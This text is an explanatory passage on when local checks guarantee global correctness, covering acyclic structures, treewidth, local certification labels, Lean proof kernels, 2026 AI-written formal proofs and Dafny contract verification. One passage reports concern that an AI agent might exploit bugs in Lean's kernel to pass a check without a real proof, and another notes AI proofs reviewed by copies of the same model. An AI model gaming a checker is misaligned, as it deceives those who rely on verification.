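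Agreement requires more than that two claims can both be true. Suppose the first claim is that stock control uses the old list, the second is that stock control and accounts use the same list, and the third is that accounts uses the new list. Any two can be true together but all three can't, even though they don't form a ring. The tables disagree here because the first judge allows stock control only the old list, while the second allows either. If the second judge strikes out whatever the first table excludes, only "both old" remains, which clearly contradicts the third claim. In the shop where all three departments must differ, striking out removes nothing, because every table allows both lists for both of its departments. Every pair of tables therefore agrees, and the conflict stays hidden.

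Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in 1983, for database tables, that pairwise agreement guarantees global consistency exactly when the structure is acyclic. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, list several equivalent definitions of "acyclic". According to one, the pieces already form a junction tree as they stand, so nobody has to merge them into larger groups. Another is a test called Graham's algorithm, which is easy to do by hand:

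1. Write down the set of quantities that each piece involves.
2. Cross out any quantity that appears in only one piece.
3. Delete any piece whose remaining quantities all appear in another piece.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything.

The structure is acyclic if the test removes everything. With the pieces {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the test crosses out A because it appears in only one piece, deletes the leftover {B} because it lies inside {B, C}, and continues until nothing remains. It can't remove anything from a ring, because every quantity appears in two pieces and no piece contains another.

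Adding a piece that covers all three departments makes the shop example acyclic, because that piece contains all three pairs. The judge of that piece checks eight combinations and finds that none works. A junction tree does the same for larger structures, but it makes the groups larger.

The guarantee holds because the pieces of an acyclic structure can be added in an order where everything a new piece shares with the earlier pieces is contained in one of them. Suppose a master table exists for the pieces added so far. The new piece agrees with that one earlier piece about everything they share, so it also agrees with the master table, and joining the two loses no row from either. Repeating this step produces a master table for the whole structure.

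Atserias and Kolaitis also show that every cyclic structure allows a hidden conflict. Ignoring enough of the quantities reduces any cyclic structure either to a ring or to a set of *n* quantities with *n* pieces that each leave out a different one. In a ring of yes-or-no quantities, suppose one piece requires its two values to differ and every other piece requires its two values to match. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the first piece has an odd sum and the others have even sums, so the total must be odd. But each quantity is in two pieces, so the total must also be even. No master table can therefore exist, although every two tables agree. The proof for the other pattern uses remainders after division by *n* − 1 instead of odd and even numbers.

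An output with a cyclic structure can still be correct. The ring of a hundred departments is consistent when "different" appears in an even number of claims. The theorem implies only that pairwise agreement no longer proves the whole is consistent.

The same limit applies to judges who report probabilities. Suppose three judges each assess a different pair of three departments, and each estimates a 90% chance that the pair use different lists. All three judges think each department is equally likely to use either of two lists. Each estimate is possible on its own, and any two are compatible. But at most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 200%, and these add up to 270%. Vorob'ev had characterised the structures that rule out this kind of conflict in a 1962 paper, but the database researchers were apparently unaware of it. Atserias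 and Kolaitis prove a single theorem that covers yes-or-no tables, probabilities and counts, with the same acyclicity test for all three.

They also warn about combining partial results on a cyclic structure. They take three tables of counts that do fit together and join them two at a time in two different orders. The two orders produce different results, and neither result matches all three original tables.

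### How many values must a judge consider at once?

Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) relates how much local checking a problem needs to a structural quantity called width. For any ordering of the hidden quantities, we can count how many earlier quantities share a requirement with each one. The largest count is the width of that ordering, and the width of the graph is the smallest width among all orderings.

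The level of consistency measures the amount of local checking. A problem is consistent at level *k* if, whenever *k* − 1 quantities have values that satisfy all the requirements among them, any further quantity has a value that fits with those. Freuder's condition is that the problem is consistent at every level up to some *k* greater than the width. If it holds, someone can fill in the values one at a time without having to go back and change any.

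To see why, suppose the width is *w*. Each new quantity shares requirements with at most *w* earlier ones, whose values already satisfy the requirements among themselves. Consistency at level *w* + 1 then guarantees that some value of the new quantity fits with all of them. The other earlier quantities share no requirement with the new one, so they can't conflict with it.

A tree has width 1, so judges only need to consider hidden values in pairs. The shop example has width 2, so it needs consistency at level 3. It passes at level 2, because whichever list one department uses, any other department can use the other list. But once sales uses the old list and stock control uses the new one, accounts has no list left, so the example fails at level 3.

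Freuder's width can be much smaller than the treewidth. In the ten-by-ten grid from the discussion of treewidth, an order that goes row by row gives each claim at most two earlier neighbours, the one to its left and the one above, so the width is 2, although the treewidth is 10. But if some pair of values for those two neighbours leaves no possible value for the claim, the judges must forbid that pair to reach level 3. This creates a requirement between two claims that had none before, and such requirements, which correspond to the fill-in edges of a junction tree, can raise the width. Freuder's width is therefore the right measure for a problem that already has the necessary consistency, but the treewidth is a better guide to the work involved if the judges have to establish that consistency themselves.

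### What low treewidth allows and high treewidth prevents

Courcelle's theorem guarantees a polynomial-time test for any property expressible in monadic second-order logic, on graphs whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit (Cook, Kim and Masařík, 2025, *A tight meta-theorem for LOCAL certification of MSO2 properties within bounded treewidth*). Statements in this logic can refer to nodes, edges and sets of either, and can assert that some set exists or that all sets have a property. One example is "the nodes can be divided into three sets with no edge inside any of them". The negation of this statement is also expressible, so the theorem covers many claims that no fault exists, provided someone can describe the fault as a pattern in the graph.

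The reason resembles message passing in a junction tree. For a fixed statement and width, the part of the graph on one side of a separator can affect the verdict in only a limited number of ways, and that number doesn't depend on the part's size. The algorithm finds which of these ways applies to each part and passes on only that information. But the number can be astronomically large even for a short statement, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that an efficient method exists than as a guide to building one.

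He and colleagues prove a more specific result for sets of claims, using a graph that links two claims if both belong to the same minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is a group of claims that can't all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. If the graph has treewidth *t*, finding the fewest claims to delete to make the set consistent takes about 2^(*t* + 1) steps, times a power of the number of claims and conflicts. This assumes the full list of minimal conflicts is already known, and that list can be exponentially long. The researchers don't claim that ordinary text exactly meets the structural conditions of their theorems.

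In "Can You Beat Treewidth?" (2010), Marx showed that when a graph has high treewidth, no other feature of the graph helps much in the worst case. The proof depends on the Exponential-Time Hypothesis, a standard but unproven assumption about problems such as 3SAT. Solving a 3SAT problem means choosing "yes" or "no" for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition specifies up to three answers and is met if at least one of them is chosen. The hypothesis implies that every method takes time exponential in *n* on some of these problems. The best method known as of Marx's 2021 survey took about 1.308ⁿ steps.

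For a constraint problem with *d* possible values per variable and treewidth *k*, the time that a junction tree needs and the least time that any method needs in the worst case compare as follows:

junction tree: proportional to *d*^(*k* + 1)

lower bound: *d*^(α × *k* / log *k*), for some constant α greater than zero.

Earlier results had established a similar bound for graphs in which every node has an edge to every other, but grids, or graphs in which every node has few neighbours, might still have been easier than their treewidth suggested. Marx's theorem rules this out for every kind of graph, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The proof spreads a hard 3SAT problem across a graph with high treewidth. Each node holds a group of the 3SAT variables, and because the graph is very well connected, paths through it can carry their values to wherever a condition uses them. A fast method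 for constraint problems on that graph would then give a fast method for 3SAT.

The bound depends only on which quantities the requirements link, so the content of the requirements can still make a problem easier. Marx notes that if every variable has two possible values and every constraint involves two variables, the problem can be solved efficiently for any graph. So if the shop has only two price lists, the claims about its departments are easy to settle, however many departments there are. With three lists, the general problem is NP-hard.

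Repetition can help too. If every edge of the ten-by-ten grid has the same symmetrical requirement, a judge only has to find one pair of values that meets it and alternate them like the colours of a chessboard. Marx describes a theorem by Grohe that covers such cases, where what matters is the treewidth of the smallest structure onto which the problem folds.

The lower bound also assumes the hardest possible requirements for a given graph. Most real reports probably contain much milder ones, so high treewidth suggests that checking could be difficult but doesn't prove it.

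### Labels that make local checks sound

An author who wants an output to be easy to check can attach notes to each piece. Research on local certification studies how long such notes need to be, in networks where computers must detect errors in the whole network but each sees only its neighbours. A prover that sees the whole network gives every computer a label. Each computer reads its own label and its neighbours' labels, then accepts or rejects. If the network has the property being checked, some set of labels must make every computer accept. If it doesn't, at least one computer must reject whatever the labels are, so the computers don't have to trust the prover.

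For an AI output, the prover would be the model that wrote it, the nodes would be the judges of the pieces, and the labels would be part of each piece's interface.

Label size measures the difference between written-out and hidden quantities. Suppose neighbouring departments must use different price lists and the shop has three. The prover can certify that this is possible by labelling each department with its list, which takes two bits per label. Certifying that it's impossible takes labels on the order of *n*² / log *n* bits on a general graph with *n* nodes, a result that Cook and colleagues take from Göös and Suomela. Labels of about *n*² bits are enough to certify any property, because each one can describe the entire graph. So in general, checking locally that no arrangement exists requires labels nearly as large as a description of the whole graph.

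Labels can be much shorter when treewidth is low. Cook and colleagues prove that for any fixed limit on treewidth and any property covered by Courcelle's theorem, labels of O(log *n*) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log *n*) are enough. These labels certify that the graph has the property and that its treewidth is within the limit. Each node communicates with its neighbours only once. The previous result needed labels that grew with the square of log *n*. No scheme can do better than order log *n* in general, because certifying that a graph has no cycles already requires labels of that order.

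Suppose a reviewing model claims that no choice of definitions makes the ten-claim ring report true. It has no set of definitions to show, but it can support its conclusion with a short label next to each claim, giving the nine yes-or-no answers that make up the message in the junction tree. Each judge checks 27 combinations to confirm that one message follows from the previous one, and the last judge confirms that no combination remains. The labels would be much longer for the ten-by-ten grid, where a message about ten claims would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries.

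The judges in this example already know the order of the groups. Cook and colleagues also have to certify the structure itself, since a dishonest prover could lie about it. They use an elimination tree, which arranges all the nodes like a family tree so that every edge of the graph joins a node to one of its ancestors. No edge runs between separate branches. In the simplest case, where every parent and child in this tree are also neighbours in the graph, a node's label gives its distance from the root. It also gives the identity and distance of each ancestor that has an edge to the node or to anything below it. Each node then checks four things:

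1. Unless it is the root, exactly one of its neighbours is one step closer to the root. That neighbour is its parent.
2. Every ancestor on a child's list, apart from the node itself, is also on the node's own list, and the distances match.
3. Every neighbour closer to the root is on its list, with the right distance.
4. No two distances on its list are equal, and none equals its own.

Suppose the prover hides an edge between two separate branches, from node *u* to a node *v* that is closer to the root. The third check requires *u* to list *v*. The second requires *u*'s parent to list *v* too, and so on up to the ancestor that is as far from the root as *v* is. That ancestor then lists *v* at a distance equal to its own, which violates the fourth check, so this single node detects the lie about two distant parts of the graph and rejects.

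In this simple case the label has about (2 + 2*w*) × log₂ *n* bits for an elimination tree of width *w*, plus a small constant. For a width of 2, that is about 60 bits for a thousand nodes and 120 bits for a million. Usually, though, some parents and children in the elimination tree are not neighbours in the graph, so the nodes between them must relay their information. Cook and colleagues prove a limit on the number of relays through any one node. This limit doesn't depend on *n*, but it grows doubly exponentially with the square of the width. Their theorem therefore shows that labels grow slowly as the graph gets larger, but the labels may still be too long to use in practice, even for graphs of modest width.

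Local certification also assumes that every node knows its true neighbours and checks without error. A computer in a network can nearly meet these conditions, but the judge of a paragraph often can't. As with the missing edge in the ring, if judges don't know that their claims are linked, they never compare their labels, so contradictory labels can pass.

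## Why can a formal proof be checked line by line?

Formal proofs come closer than any other kind of AI output to meeting the conditions for piece-by-piece checking. A formal proof states every step in a language precise enough for a program to check it against the rules of logic, and lists the earlier results that each step uses.

People and AI models write formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Every proof in Lean must pass a check by the kernel, a small program at the centre of the system. Other parts of Lean, or an AI model, can suggest steps, but nobody has to trust them because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

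### A four-line proof in the kernel

Consider the theorem that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof has four lines:

1. *a* = *r* + *r* for some number *r*, because *a* is even.
2. *b* = *s* + *s* for some number *s*, because *b* is even.
3. *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), by lines 1 and 2 and the regrouping lemma.
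4. *a* + *b* is even, by line 3.

The library already contains the regrouping lemma: (*w* + *x*) + (*y* + *z*) = (*w* + *y*) + (*x* + *z*) for all numbers *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*.

For lines 1 and 2, the kernel replaces the word "even" in the premises with its definition. For line 3, it substitutes the first two lines into *a* + *b* and gets (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*). It then applies the lemma with *w* and *x* set to *r*, and *y* and *z* set to *s*, which gives (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). Line 4 requires a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. The proof supplies *r* + *s*, and line 3 is the required equation. If the proof had supplied *r* instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because no line shows that *a* + *b* = *r* + *r*. Lean stores the four lines as one nested expression, but the kernel checks its parts in the same way.

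The kernel never read the proof of the regrouping lemma. It needed only the lemma's statement, which has to include every condition the lemma depends on. If the lemma held only for positive numbers, nobody could have proved it without adding that condition to the statement, and the kernel would then have required a proof that *r* and *s* are positive. In the tutoring analysis, by contrast, the judge of claim 7 could not tell that the drop-out figures were missing.

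A lemma's statement doesn't show which axioms its proof relies on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author could add one that assumes the conclusion. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a harmless example. A one-line theorem about remainders relied on two axioms under one version of Lean and three under the next, because Lean had found a different proof of a lemma the theorem used. The theorem meant the same in both versions. Lean can list all the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader only has to inspect the list for the final theorem.

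The kernel had to unfold the definition of "even" three times, so a definition's interface, unlike a lemma's, is its entire content.

### Tangled proofs

Suppose a proof has a hundred lines and each line cites all the earlier ones. Its dependency graph has a treewidth of 99, but because the proof states every line in full, the kernel only has to look up 4,950 citations. A line with more citations takes more work to check, but the work grows in proportion to the number of citations, not exponentially with the treewidth. This counts against treewidth as a general predictor of whether an output can be checked in pieces.

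The order of the lines matters, though. If two lemmas cite each other, both could pass a local check because each follows from the other, although neither has independent support. Lean prevents this by allowing a proof to cite only results that the kernel has already accepted.

Mathematicians usually leave much more unstated. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The editor told Hales that the referees had tested many statements and found each one correct, but could not certify the whole proof and had run out of energy.

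The referees' local checks all passed, but they did not settle whether the whole proof was correct. The proof had to rule out about 5,000 possible arrangements, and a mistake in any one of them could have invalidated it, so a sample of correct statements proved little about the rest. The text also relied on computer calculations that the referees could not practically follow step by step. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which a proof assistant finished checking in 2014. Hales recalls that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The proof assistant's kernel can check each step with little work because people have already written every step out.

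AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days.

### How much must a checker remember?

The pebble game, which computer scientists use to study memory, measures how many earlier results a checker must hold at once. A pebble on a step means that the checker has verified that step and still remembers it. There are two rules:

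1. The checker may place a pebble on a step if every step it cites has one. A step that cites nothing can get a pebble at any time.
2. The checker may remove any pebble at any time.

The aim is to put a pebble on the final theorem while using as few pebbles at once as possible.

Suppose Lemma 2 cites Lemma 1, Lemma 4 cites Lemmas 2 and 3, and the theorem cites Lemmas 1 and 4. With four pebbles, a checker verifies the four lemmas in order, forgets Lemmas 2 and 3, and verifies the theorem, which makes five checks. With three pebbles, the checker needs all three for Lemmas 2, 3 and 4, so it has to forget Lemma 1 and verify it again before the theorem, which makes six checks. Verifying Lemma 1 twice may take a lot of extra work if its proof is a hundred pages long. On some graphs, removing a few pebbles increases the number of checks exponentially.

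The pattern of citations determines how many pebbles a proof needs. A chain of fifteen steps, each citing the one before, needs two. Fifteen steps arranged like a knockout tournament, where eight results combine into four, then two, then one, need five. If each of the fifteen steps cites all the earlier ones, the checker needs fifteen. The chain and the tournament are both trees, so they have the same treewidth even though they need different numbers of pebbles.

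Treewidth puts an upper bound on the number of pebbles. A graph of treewidth *w* always has a separator of at most *w* + 1 steps whose removal leaves no part with more than half of the graph. The checker can verify the separator's steps in order and remember them all. To verify each one, it works inside one part at a time and splits that part in the same way. If no step cites more than two others, each halving adds at most about *w* + 3 pebbles, so *n* steps need at most about (*w* + 3) × log₂ *n*. For a thousand steps and a treewidth of 2, that is about 50, although the checker may have to verify some steps many times. Without a limit on treewidth, the number of pebbles can grow almost in proportion to the length of the proof. High treewidth can therefore make a proof hard to follow for anyone who can't keep many results in mind, although the local checks remain sound.

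A computer can avoid the problem by never removing a pebble. Lean keeps every statement it has accepted, so a large proof can require a lot of memory. A person or a model with a limited context can do the same with a reliable record of the statements that have passed, like the one the *Danus* system keeps for its AI workers.

People who want to understand a proof can't delegate remembering its claims so easily. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Although the proof already had a Lean certificate, when Moshkovitz wanted to know what one central component was supposed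 to achieve, a model had to combine claims from all over the paper.

### Dividing a proof among many authors

Because a proof that cites a lemma relies only on the lemma's statement, people can also write the pieces separately. Many Lean projects publish a blueprint, a graph of the planned lemmas that gives each one's statement and shows which ones already have a formal proof. Anyone can choose an unfinished lemma and prove it without knowing how others will prove the ones it cites. In 2023 Terence Tao and a group of volunteers used a blueprint to formalise a newly proved conjecture about sums of sets in about three weeks.

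A workshop on the prime number theorem, which describes how often primes occur, worked in much the same way. A participant quoted in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recalled that the group spent five eight-hour days completing separate goals, until only the last step remained. Later projects can use the lemmas without revisiting their proofs. Mathlib now has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales.

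This division depends on the statements staying fixed. If someone discovers that a lemma is false and weakens it, every proof that cites it may need repair. A proof whose lemmas depend heavily on one another is therefore hard to change, even though it is easy to check.

### The AI-written proofs of 2026

The largest test of line-by-line checking came on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis restricts where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, can equal zero. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

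The individual pieces are small. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a count of 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, which works out at roughly 21 lines for each. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument, and no one else could explain it from beginning to end either. Yet one day after its release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification rested on four findings:

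1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, and dozens of people had reproduced the same result.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent kernels.

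*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the automatic checks. One proof-checking kernel tested the 175,187 files one at a time. It reached its step limit on five of them and accepted those when Sutherland raised the limit. Another kernel accepted all 1,468,418 declarations, Lean's term for individual definitions and theorems, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. By contrast, twelve referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture without being able to certify it.

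On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. They show that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a quantity defined from a grid of numbers, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean version had 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). No mathematician had read through Anthropic's proof when it appeared, but Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), considers the Lean versions much stronger evidence of correctness than a journal normally requires.

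All these local checks depend on the kernel. A bug in the kernel could let the same kind of mistake pass in any of a million places, and repeating the check with the same kernel would not catch it. The risk became more pressing in 2026, when AI models helped find several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but some people worried that an agent might find this easier than writing a real proof.

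Lean's developers responded by adding kernels that other people had written independently, since two separate programs are unlikely to share a bug. They also added con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that a compiler bug could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also made a version in the programming language Rust, which uses a different compiler. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

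### Does the statement mean what it should?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because it refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

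Lean accepts this as a properly written statement but would reject any attempt to prove it, because it is false. A misstatement that is true is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no numbers would meet the condition, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

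How much a person has to read varies greatly. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Mathlib. The statement comes from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adapted the wording to suit the proof. But the statement relies on a great deal of Mathlib. In Sutherland's log, the hypothesis and four related theorems, together with everything needed to state them, come to 51,692 declarations. That is about 3.5% of the declarations in the full proof, and experts had already vetted the relevant definitions.

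Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. According to the Xena Project, formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain definitions that affect its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and he considered Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. Presumably, a mistake in one of them would have left the list of groups incomplete and made the theorem false.

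There seems to be no reliable general rate for misstated theorems, but the OpenAI release in October 2026 gives some idea of how often formal proofs cover less than the paper they accompany. About 290 of its results came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean file proves only a corollary. Someone who saw that the code compiled, and didn't compare the two statements, could easily think the conjecture itself had been formally proved. Artificial Wasteland made this mistake on its own website, where 13 statements claimed more than its Lean files proved, even though six kernels had accepted all 26 files.

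The same gap appeared when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October that their models had disproved the Exponential-Time Hypothesis. Marx's argument that no method can do much better than a junction tree assumes this hypothesis, so it no longer proves a lower bound, although high treewidth may still make some problems hard. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. The kernel checks the steps without relying on those reviewers, but checking that the formal theorem matches the printed one does rely on them, and they may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the proof.

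## When can software be verified part by part?

A verifier can check software one function at a time if every function has a contract, a precise statement of what the function needs and what it delivers. A contract works like a lemma's statement in a formal proof, because the verifier can rely on it when checking code that calls the function, without reading the function's own code. But a contract has to cover more than a lemma's statement does, because a function can run forever or change data that other functions use.

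### How contracts work

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets programmers write contracts next to the code. A contract has three main parts:

- The precondition must be true when the function starts.
- The postcondition must be true when the function returns.
- The frame condition lists the data that the function may change.

Logicians write the first two as {P} C {Q}. This means that if P is true when the code C starts, Q is true when C finishes, if it finishes.

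Suppose a function called DigitSum adds up the digits of a whole number, so that DigitSum(25) is 7. A second function, MakeSlots, calls DigitSum and creates a list with that many slots. A list can't have a negative length. The two contracts are:

DigitSum(*n*): requires *n* ≥ 0, ensures result ≤ *n*

MakeSlots(*n*): requires *n* ≥ 0, ensures that the list has at most *n* slots

DigitSum passes its check because a number's digits never add up to more than the number itself. MakeSlots fails because the verifier has to show that the list's length is at least zero, using only the facts that *n* ≥ 0 and that DigitSum's result is at most *n*. The contract allows DigitSum(25) to be −3. The program is correct and will never create a list of negative length, but the proof fails because DigitSum's postcondition is slightly too weak. Adding "result ≥ 0" to it makes both functions pass.

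A postcondition can also be too strong. If it were "result ≥ 1", MakeSlots would pass but DigitSum would fail, because DigitSum(0) is 0. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to consider the code on both sides of it. Checking is easier, because each side can be checked alone.

The separate checks combine through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the verifier checks each function on the assumption that the functions it calls meet their contracts. This is sound even when two functions call each other, though two lemmas that cite each other would be circular. A program's steps happen in order, so any run that violates a contract has a first violation. If that violation is of a precondition, the calling function caused it even though every earlier call had met its contract, which the check of the calling function rules out. If it is of a postcondition, the function returned a bad result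 even though its precondition held and every call inside it had met its contract, which the function's own check rules out. Therefore no run can violate a contract.

The argument covers only functions that finish. A function that does nothing except call itself never returns, so it meets every postcondition, including "0 = 1". Dafny therefore also requires a proof of termination, which usually shows that some quantity gets smaller with every call and can't shrink forever.

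Loops need an interface of their own, called a loop invariant, which must be true before and after every pass. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. It keeps a counter *i* and a running total *s*, both starting at 0, and the invariant is *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2. Each pass raises the counter by one and adds the new value to the total, which gives

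*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2.

This is the invariant again, with *i* + 1 in place of *i*, so one small check covers every iteration, however many there are. When the loop stops, *i* equals *n*, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

### What a function leaves unchanged

Suppose a program holds the balances of 1,000 customers, and a function called Withdraw takes £30 from one balance. A caller may also rely on the other 999 balances staying the same. If Withdraw's contract had to list everything the function doesn't change, it would be very long and would need rewriting whenever anyone added new data to the program.

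Separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2001, solves this with the frame rule:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

The symbol ∗ means that the two statements are about separate parts of the computer's memory. The code C must also not reassign any variable that R mentions. Suppose P is "account A holds £100", Q is "account A holds £70" and R is "account B holds £50". Someone who has verified that Withdraw takes account A from £100 to £70 can conclude that account B still holds £50, although Withdraw's contract doesn't mention account B.

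The rule would give a wrong answer if A and B were two names for the same account, which programmers call aliasing. The condition that A and B occupy separate memory prevents this. Dafny's frame condition does a similar job. If Withdraw lists only account A as changeable, the verifier rejects any code for Withdraw that changes another existing account. It also requires proof that A and B are different before calling code can rely on B's balance being unchanged.

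The frame rule lets a verifier prove that an edge is absent from a dependency graph. When two functions in verified software work on separate data, the verifier has confirmed that there is no edge between them. Anyone who draws the graph of a research report, however, risks missing an edge between any two claims they leave unconnected. This happened with the ring of ten offices, where a missing edge made the report look easier to check than it was and no local check could reveal the mistake.

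Programs that do several things at once need wider interfaces. If another part of the program can change account A while Withdraw is running, a precondition that was true at the start may become false before Withdraw finishes. The contract then also has to cover what the rest of the program may do while Withdraw runs.

### Can models write the contracts?

An AI system that writes a program could also write its contracts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested this with the DafnyCOMP benchmark. They built each program by chaining two to five functions from programming exercises, so that each function's output was the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs from Python into Dafny and wrote contracts that the verifier accepted. The researchers then deleted the contracts from 300 of these programs and asked 13 models to write new ones. A model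 succeeded if Dafny accepted the completed program.

The models almost always failed. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs given eight tries at each. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.7% for eight tries, compared with 58% on an earlier benchmark of single functions, but the 13 rates in their results table average only about 1.3%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) published a second version under the same title, covering the 300 chains and 100 programs whose calls form other acyclic graphs. In that version, the best model reached 2% on the chains in eight tries, and models still had difficulty with the other graphs.

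These contracts were not easy to write, even though a chain of calls has a treewidth of only 1. Each edge in the graph represented several data dependencies, which treewidth doesn't count. The programs in the first version averaged 3.2 functions, or about two boundaries between functions, and had 8.4 data dependencies across those boundaries, roughly four per edge.

Joining functions together probably accounts for only part of the drop from 58% to 3.7%. The two benchmarks use different programs and tasks, and the DafnyCOMP functions came from the most complex 30% or so of their collection. A fairer comparison would have the same models write contracts for the same functions one at a time and then in chains.

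Xu and colleagues also sorted 900 failures by cause. In 39%, a contract was too weak, too strong or inconsistent with its neighbours. One example is a digit-sum function that lacks the postcondition "result ≥ 0", as in the MakeSlots program. In another 22%, the code and its annotations contradicted each other, and one model asserted that 0 ≥ 1. Failures of inductive reasoning, such as loop invariants that didn't hold after a pass through the loop, made up 14%, and the rest were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. Faulty interfaces were therefore the largest cause but accounted for fewer than half of the failures. Dafny had accepted the original contracts of all 300 programs, so the checking worked.

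These results, which the first version of the paper attributes to the architecture of language models, may instead reflect a lack of feedback from the verifier. When the researchers built the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original contracts by translating small fragments, having Dafny check each one, and correcting errors for up to ten rounds. It succeeded on 564 of 1,200 programs, or 47%. When the same model had to restore the deleted contracts without feedback, its success rate was 3.3% in eight tries. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because in the first task the model also wrote the Dafny code and could choose a form that was easy to verify, but the difference is large enough to suggest that feedback matters a great deal.

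Early trials of the same construction process give a rare hint that the shape of the graph matters. The process succeeded on 47% of chains but on fewer than 8% of programs with arbitrary call graphs. The researchers don't report how many programs these trials included, and they used the trials only to justify building the first version from chains.

Later systems rely heavily on feedback. In AxDafny, built by Breen and colleagues (and called *DafnyProver* in a conference abstract), a model proposes a Dafny file, the verifier returns its errors with their locations, and the model tries again, keeping notes on what it has learned. The older benchmark DafnyBench has 782 programs with the loop invariants and other hints removed. The best system in the original 2024 study restored enough hints to verify 68% of the programs. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) reached 86% with a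 library of proof strategies, and AxDafny reached 92.7% without one. AxDafny used Gemini 3.1 Pro for that result, and the model got 68.5% in a single attempt.

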